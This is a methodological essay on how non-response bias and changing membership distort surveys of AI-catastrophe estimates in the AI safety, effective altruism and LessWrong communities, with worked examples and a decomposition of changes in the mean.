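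Outside events can change *k* even when the organiser runs each survey the same way. One critic told Scientific American in early 2024 that effective altruism's reputation was deteriorating and that a backlash was coming. If sceptics became less willing to answer surveys from organisations linked to the movement, estimates would rise without anyone becoming more worried. As the subject became more familiar, mildly interested people may also have become more willing to answer, which would probably have lowered estimates.

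### Why outsiders can't provide the correction

The 5% from AI researchers in general and the 25% from the summit describe different populations, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of the bias. Selection into the field seriously biases the 25% when someone cites it as expert opinion on how dangerous AI is, but not when the aim is to find out what the concerned community thinks, because being concerned is what defines that community.

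The gap also can't show whether the community changed its mind, because it can widen or narrow when outsiders change theirs. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability researchers gave that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. One forum commenter suspected that many researchers enter 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, the median could stay at 5% even if their views changed considerably. Outsiders' estimates are more useful for identifying causes. If their estimates and the community's both jumped in the same month, a public event would be a more likely cause than a change in who joined the community.

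### What organisers can do

The easiest remedy is to publish how many people received the survey, how many answered, and how many of those refused publication. Without the first number, nobody can calculate even the widest bounds, but it needn't be exact. If Bensinger's count of 117 was wrong by ten, his bounds would move by only one or two points. Müller and Bostrom sent most people a personal link that nobody else could use, which gave them an exact count and prevented responses through forwarded links.

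Organisers can also compare early answers with late ones, assuming that people who reply only after several reminders resemble those who never reply. Suppose that an organiser asks 100 people. Twenty answer immediately, with a mean of 45%. Another 15 answer after one reminder and average 38%, and ten answer after a second reminder and average 31%. The published mean would be about 40%. If the remaining 55 continued the pattern and averaged around 25%, the mean for all 100 would be about 32%. The assumption can be wrong, since late respondents may just have been on holiday, but a steep decline like this one is a warning that the published mean may be too high. Reminders also raise the response rate, which in the 2022 AI Impacts survey went from 8–9% to about 17% as a result.

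A third check is to look up the traits of people who didn't answer. Grace and colleagues did this for many researchers and found, for instance, that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. It would be easier in a community of a few hundred people, since most people's employers, job titles and publications are public, and some have published a p(doom). Organisers could then reweight the answers, as in the Müller and Bostrom example. For Bensinger's misalignment question, weighting MIRI staff by their share of places (17 of 117) would move the mean only from 40% to about 42%, assuming nobody who left the employer field blank worked at MIRI.

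The strongest remedy is to follow up a random sample of the people who didn't answer, because it gives direct evidence about them. Suppose Bensinger had picked 20 of these 73 people at random and persuaded them all to answer. If their answers had varied as much as the ones he already had, his estimate of the mean for the whole list would have had a margin of error of about seven points either way, instead of a range 62 points wide.

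Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to take part, but only three replied. They compared these three people's forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive with those of earlier respondents, and found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. They acknowledged that three answers were too few for a confident judgement.

Paying people might raise response rates, up to a point. In 2023 Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one trial group and nothing to another, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. lilly proposed asking fewer people and offering each $100, and Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure non-response bias. Grace answered that a $100 offer the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate. For a list of about a hundred people who mostly know each other,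 a phone call with a single question would probably work better than offering either sum.

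## Separating changes of mind from changes of membership

Even if everyone on Bensinger's list had answered in 2021 and every guest had answered before the 2026 summit, the two averages could still differ because the organisers had asked different people. To find out whether anybody changed their mind, a researcher has to know who answered both times.

### What a change in a mean consists of

The people in any pair of surveys fall into three groups. Stayers answered both, leavers answered only the earlier one, and joiners answered only the later one. The change in the mean then splits exactly into three parts:

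*M*₂ − *M*₁ = *w* × (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *w* × (*S*₁ − *M*₁) + (1 − *w*) × (*J* − *M*₁)

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the means for all respondents at the earlier and later dates. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the stayers' means at those dates, *J* is the joiners' mean, and *w* is the share of later respondents who are stayers.

Only the *S*₂ − *S*₁ term reflects changes of mind, and it is weighted by the stayers' share. The *S*₁ − *M*₁ term is the effect of people leaving. It is zero if the leavers had typical views and positive if they were less worried than the stayers. The *J* − *M*₁ term is positive if the joiners are more worried than the old group was.

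Suppose that 100 people average 30%. Twenty of them leave, and those twenty also averaged 30%. The 80 who stay become less worried and now average 25%, while 120 newcomers average 40%. Stayers are now 40% of the group, so the change is

0.4 × (25 − 30) + 0.4 × (30 − 30) + 0.6 × (40 − 30) = −2 + 0 + 6 = 4

The mean rises from 30% to 34%, so it would be correct to report that the group had become more worried, even though the people who had been in it all along had become less worried.

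If the twenty leavers had averaged 10%, the other 80 would have started at an average of 35%. Suppose their average also fell by five points, to 30%. The mean for all 200 would then be 36%, because losing the leavers' low estimates raises it by two points, which cancels the effect of the stayers' change of mind.

We usually don't know what the people who stayed in the group think, but a rough test is still possible. If none of them changed their minds and those who left held typical views, the newcomers' average must differ from the old average by the total change divided by the newcomers' share of the group. For example, if the average rose by four points and 60% of the group is new, the newcomers' average must be about seven points above the old one. If a gap that large is plausible, changes in membership alone could explain the rise.

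Medians can't be broken down this way, but an organiser can publish the stayers' median at both dates next to the overall one. The three groups are also based on who answered rather than who belongs to the community, so someone who still works on alignment but ignored the second email counts as a leaver. The leavers' part of the formula therefore includes some non-response.

### How much the field has grown

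According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), AI safety had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Technical workers grew from 300 to 600, and non-technical workers, such as those in policy and advocacy, from 100 to 500. Even if nobody had left, about 700 of the 1,100 (64%) would be newcomers.

The 2022 count may have been too low. The later data fit 21% annual growth in technical staff, which implies about 350 in 2022 and lowers the minimum share of newcomers to 59%. Similarly, about 60% of AE Studio's alignment sample from early 2024 had been in the field for less than two years.

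The counts are rough. The analyst used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated their staff numbers. An academic commented that the total leaves out many people who do safety research at universities without belonging to a safety organisation, and expected this to outweigh any overcounting. However, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

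The list of organisations gives some idea of who the newcomers are. Its entries add up to about 40% of the 2025 staff working at organisations founded in 2023 or later, or at new branches of older ones. The two largest are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (75 people) and the European AI Office (50). They are followed by METR (31), which tests what AI systems can do, Goodfire (29), a company that studies the inner workings of models, and the campaign group Pause AI (20). Civil servants in Brussels and campaigners for a halt to AI development presumably give quite different estimates, so the newcomers could have raised or lowered the average.

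Of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's 2021 survey, 10 worked at FHI and five at MIRI. FHI closed in 2024, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the same year for the end of MIRI's technical work. A repeat of the survey at the same seven organisations would therefore miss many of the original respondents, even if they still work on AI safety elsewhere.

Nobody appears to have published a full count of the AI safety field for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to guess that the people who focus on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. An estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships, which are training programmes for would-be researchers, in 2026. That is about twice the size of the whole field in 2025.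 If only a fifth of them stayed, they would make up more than a quarter of the enlarged field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the views of the people who choose the fellows may also affect the field's average estimate of catastrophe.

### Support for AI risk in the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, a large questionnaire for effective altruists in general. It covers which causes people think deserve priority, which is related to p(doom) but not the same. The researcher who objected to AE Studio's findings described the EA Survey's results in that exchange.

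Across the whole sample, global poverty ranked slightly ahead of AI risk. In the 2022 data, highly engaged people gave AI risk, biosecurity and animal welfare higher priority than less engaged people did, and gave global poverty lower priority. The most engaged category is for people who help lead a local group or work at an effective altruist organisation. AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities among the more than 500 respondents who worked at such organisations and the more than 800 who did direct work on a cause.

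There are two possible explanations for this pattern. People may come to care more about AI as they get more involved, because they read more about it and meet people who work on it. Or those who never find the case convincing may drift away, leaving those who were always inclined to agree. Either process could also have caused the growth in support for causes like AI risk that the researcher reported.

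A change in who answers a survey can shift its results even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 engaged people and 50 casual ones answer a survey, and 60% of the engaged group and 20% of the casual group rank AI as the top priority. Overall support is 40%. If half of the casual group loses interest and skips the next survey, and everyone's opinion stays the same, support rises to 47%.

Some evidence suggests that the emphasis on AI puts people off. Among respondents who told Rethink Priorities they were dissatisfied with effective altruism, 22% gave its choice of causes as a reason, and 16% specifically mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future. If these people are more likely to leave, support for prioritizing AI risk will rise among those who remain.

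LessWrong may have lost readers in the same way. In December 2023, 452 census respondents rated from 1 to 10 how good it had been for the world that the site had come to have so much AI alignment content. The median was 7, but 91 people (20%) answered 4 or lower. These 91 had not left yet, and readers who had already left because of the AI content were unlikely to see the census.

Splitting respondents by when they joined helps to distinguish changes of mind from changes of membership. The table gives invented figures for the share of people who put AI first.

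| Joined | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2018–2020 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2021 or later | none yet | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone | 35% | 41% | 47% |

Overall support rises by 12 points because the share of the sample who joined before 2018 falls from 70% to 50% and then 30%, while the newest group's share grows from zero to 40%. If people had been changing their minds, support would rise within each row. But a row could also rise because unconvinced people left that group, so a rising row is weaker evidence that people changed their minds than a flat row is that the overall increase came from changes in membership.

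### Returning respondents in the LessWrong census

The census is the only source that could separate changes of mind from changes of membership for part of the community, because Screwtape records whether respondents have taken it before.

| Round | Had answered an earlier round | Had not | Preferred not to say | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (held in early 2023) | 24.7% | 72.0% | 3.3% | 30.1 |
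| 2023 | 30.7% | 64.6% | 4.6% | 30.5 |
| 2024 | 51.7% | 43.9% | 4.4% | 32.0 |

Respondents' ages also suggest turnover. According to *2022 Survey Results*, the mean age was 27 in every round from 2009 to 2014. If the same people had answered in 2014 and early 2023, the mean age would have risen to about 35, but it was 30. Between the last two rounds, however, the mean age rose by a year and a half in one year, which fits the large increase in the share of returning respondents.

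Even with that increase, at least 398 of the 558 people who answered in December 2023 (71%) did not respond a year later. At most 160 of the 279 respondents in 2024 could have answered the 2023 round, counting everyone who skipped the question or preferred not to say.

Many of the first-time respondents weren't new to LessWrong. In 2024, 44% of respondents had never taken the census before, but only about 10% had been in the community for a year or less, and three-quarters had been there for about two and a half years or longer. Differences between first-time and returning respondents therefore partly reflect who notices the survey or bothers to take it. Length of membership would identify newcomers better if people remembered it accurately, but some clearly don't. In 2023, four people said they had been in the community for five years or less and also that they had been there since the site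 began.

Screwtape has kept the personal ID key to find out whether contact with LessWrong makes people more rational. The key would work just as well for the catastrophe question if he reversed the older answers to match the 2024 wording.

Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. No title in LessWrong's index of survey posts mentions returning respondents. In his report on the December 2023 survey, Screwtape looked for groups of people moving through the data from one year to the next. He noticed, for example, unusually many 21- and 23-year-olds in 2011 and 22- and 24-year-olds in 2012. These could be the same people a year older, but he couldn't confirm it from the charts, and he didn't match individuals.

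Outsiders can't do the matching, because Screwtape removed the ID key from the public 2023 file to protect respondents' privacy. He left in the question about earlier rounds, though, so anyone can compare returning and first-time respondents within that year. If their mean answers to the catastrophe question differed by only a point or two, a change in the mix of the two groups could have had little effect on the overall mean.

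A matched sample would also be more precise than two separate ones. Answers to the catastrophe question have a standard deviation of about 32 points, so comparing the 493 people who answered it in 2023 with the 236 who did in 2024 gives a margin of error of about five points either way. If 100 people had answered both times, with a correlation of 0.9 between their two answers, the margin would be less than three points, because subtracting each person's earlier answer from their later one cancels out their general outlook. The result would describe only the kind of reader who comes back, but it could not be caused by a change in who answered.

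The next round may not help much. In *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), Screwtape promised an analysis in late January 2026, but the index listed no results in June. The round may also have been designed in a way that brought in more new people. In *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments*, Screwtape asked for questions from nine neighbouring groups, including effective altruists, forecasters, AI alignment researchers and listeners of *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. More respondents from those groups would again lower the share who had taken the survey before.

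### Asking people how their own estimate moved

Survey organisers who have no earlier answers to compare can ask people whether they have changed their mind. Clarke and colleagues did this in 2020, but only for the "Superintelligence" scenario, and two years before ChatGPT. Bensinger did not ask this in his 2021 survey, nor did Screwtape in the 2022 to 2024 censuses, so neither source can show how many individuals became more or less worried as language models improved.

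The remaining evidence is mostly people's public explanations of their own estimates. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Robins's estimate also rose sharply, while that of one OpenAI researcher in Bensinger's survey had barely changed in two years. These cases show that some people's estimates changed by a large proportion, but not which direction of change was more common.

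It would help to add the question "What would you have answered in November 2022?" The average difference between that answer and today's estimates how much the stayers changed their minds, without needing an earlier survey. However, people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones, which would hide real changes. Others may wrongly remember becoming steadily more worried with each new model. Screwtape could measure these errors in the census by comparing what returning respondents remember with what they actually answered.

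It is safer to ask the same people the same question again. A commenter on *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post about that year's survey of AI researchers, said his team did this in 2019. The team reworded many questions from the 2016 survey, but people who had also answered in 2016 got exactly the same questions they had been asked before, including those on when advanced AI would arrive. Their answers from the two years are therefore comparable, but other people's answers to the reworded questions can't be compared with the 2016 answers.

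Kestin and Soares's before-and-after survey at Harvard has the same advantage, but it measures the effect of one evening of argument, which could be quite different from the effect of several years of new models.

### Changes that newcomers alone could explain

Dividing a change in the mean by the newcomers' share is a rough test that works for any pair of means, and the table applies it to the census and the researcher surveys. The last column gives the mean that newcomers would need if the stayers hadn't changed their answers and the leavers were typical. For the census, the newcomers' share is the proportion of first-time respondents among those who gave a clear answer. There is no published record of who answered more than one of the 2020, 2021 and 2026 surveys, so the 60% in those rows is an assumption based on the growth of the field.

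| Comparison | Change in mean | Share of newcomers | Newcomers' mean needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 2014 to early 2023 | 28% to 41% | 74% | 45% |
| Census, early 2023 to December 2023 | 41% to 42% | 68% | 43% |
| Census, December 2023 to December 2024 | 42% to 39% | 46% | 34% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020, to the 2026 summit | 23% to 34% | 60% | 41% |
| Bensinger's misalignment question, 2021, to the 2026 summit | 40% to 34% | 60% | 30% |

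Changes in membership alone could explain the two small changes in the census since early 2023 if newcomers differed from the old group by about two points and eight points respectively. Gaps of that size are ordinary, so neither change is evidence that anyone changed their mind. The same is true of the fall from Bensinger's 40% to the summit's 34%, even before allowing for the different questions. Explaining the rise from 23% to 34% this way would take a gap of 18 points, which is large but not far-fetched, since the medians for Bensinger's technical and strategy researchers were 18.5 points apart on the misalignment question.

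The rise in the census between 2014 and early 2023 is harder to explain by newcomers alone, because first-time respondents would have had to be 17 points more worried than the people who answered in 2014. In 2011, by contrast, respondents with closer ties to LessWrong tended to be more worried. That pattern could have reversed if people who discovered the site in 2010 came for essays on reasoning and those who discovered it in 2020 came for the AI content. But the rise probably includes some real changes of mind.

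People could also have changed their minds while the average stayed flat. In December 2023 about a third of the census respondents had answered before. If their estimates had risen by ten points since the previous round, first-time respondents averaging about five points below the old mean would have cancelled the rise. So the lack of a clear trend in the census since early 2023 doesn't show that GPT-4 had no effect on readers' estimates.

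The shift in when people expect the Singularity is too large to come from newcomers alone. In 2014, only 25% of respondents expected it by 2060, compared with three-quarters in early 2023. About a quarter of the 2023 respondents were returning. If they had still held the views of 2014, about 92% of first-time respondents would have had to expect the Singularity by 2060. A gap that wide between readers of the same website is hard to believe, so many long-standing readers almost certainly came to expect the Singularity sooner, which could have raised their catastrophe estimates too.
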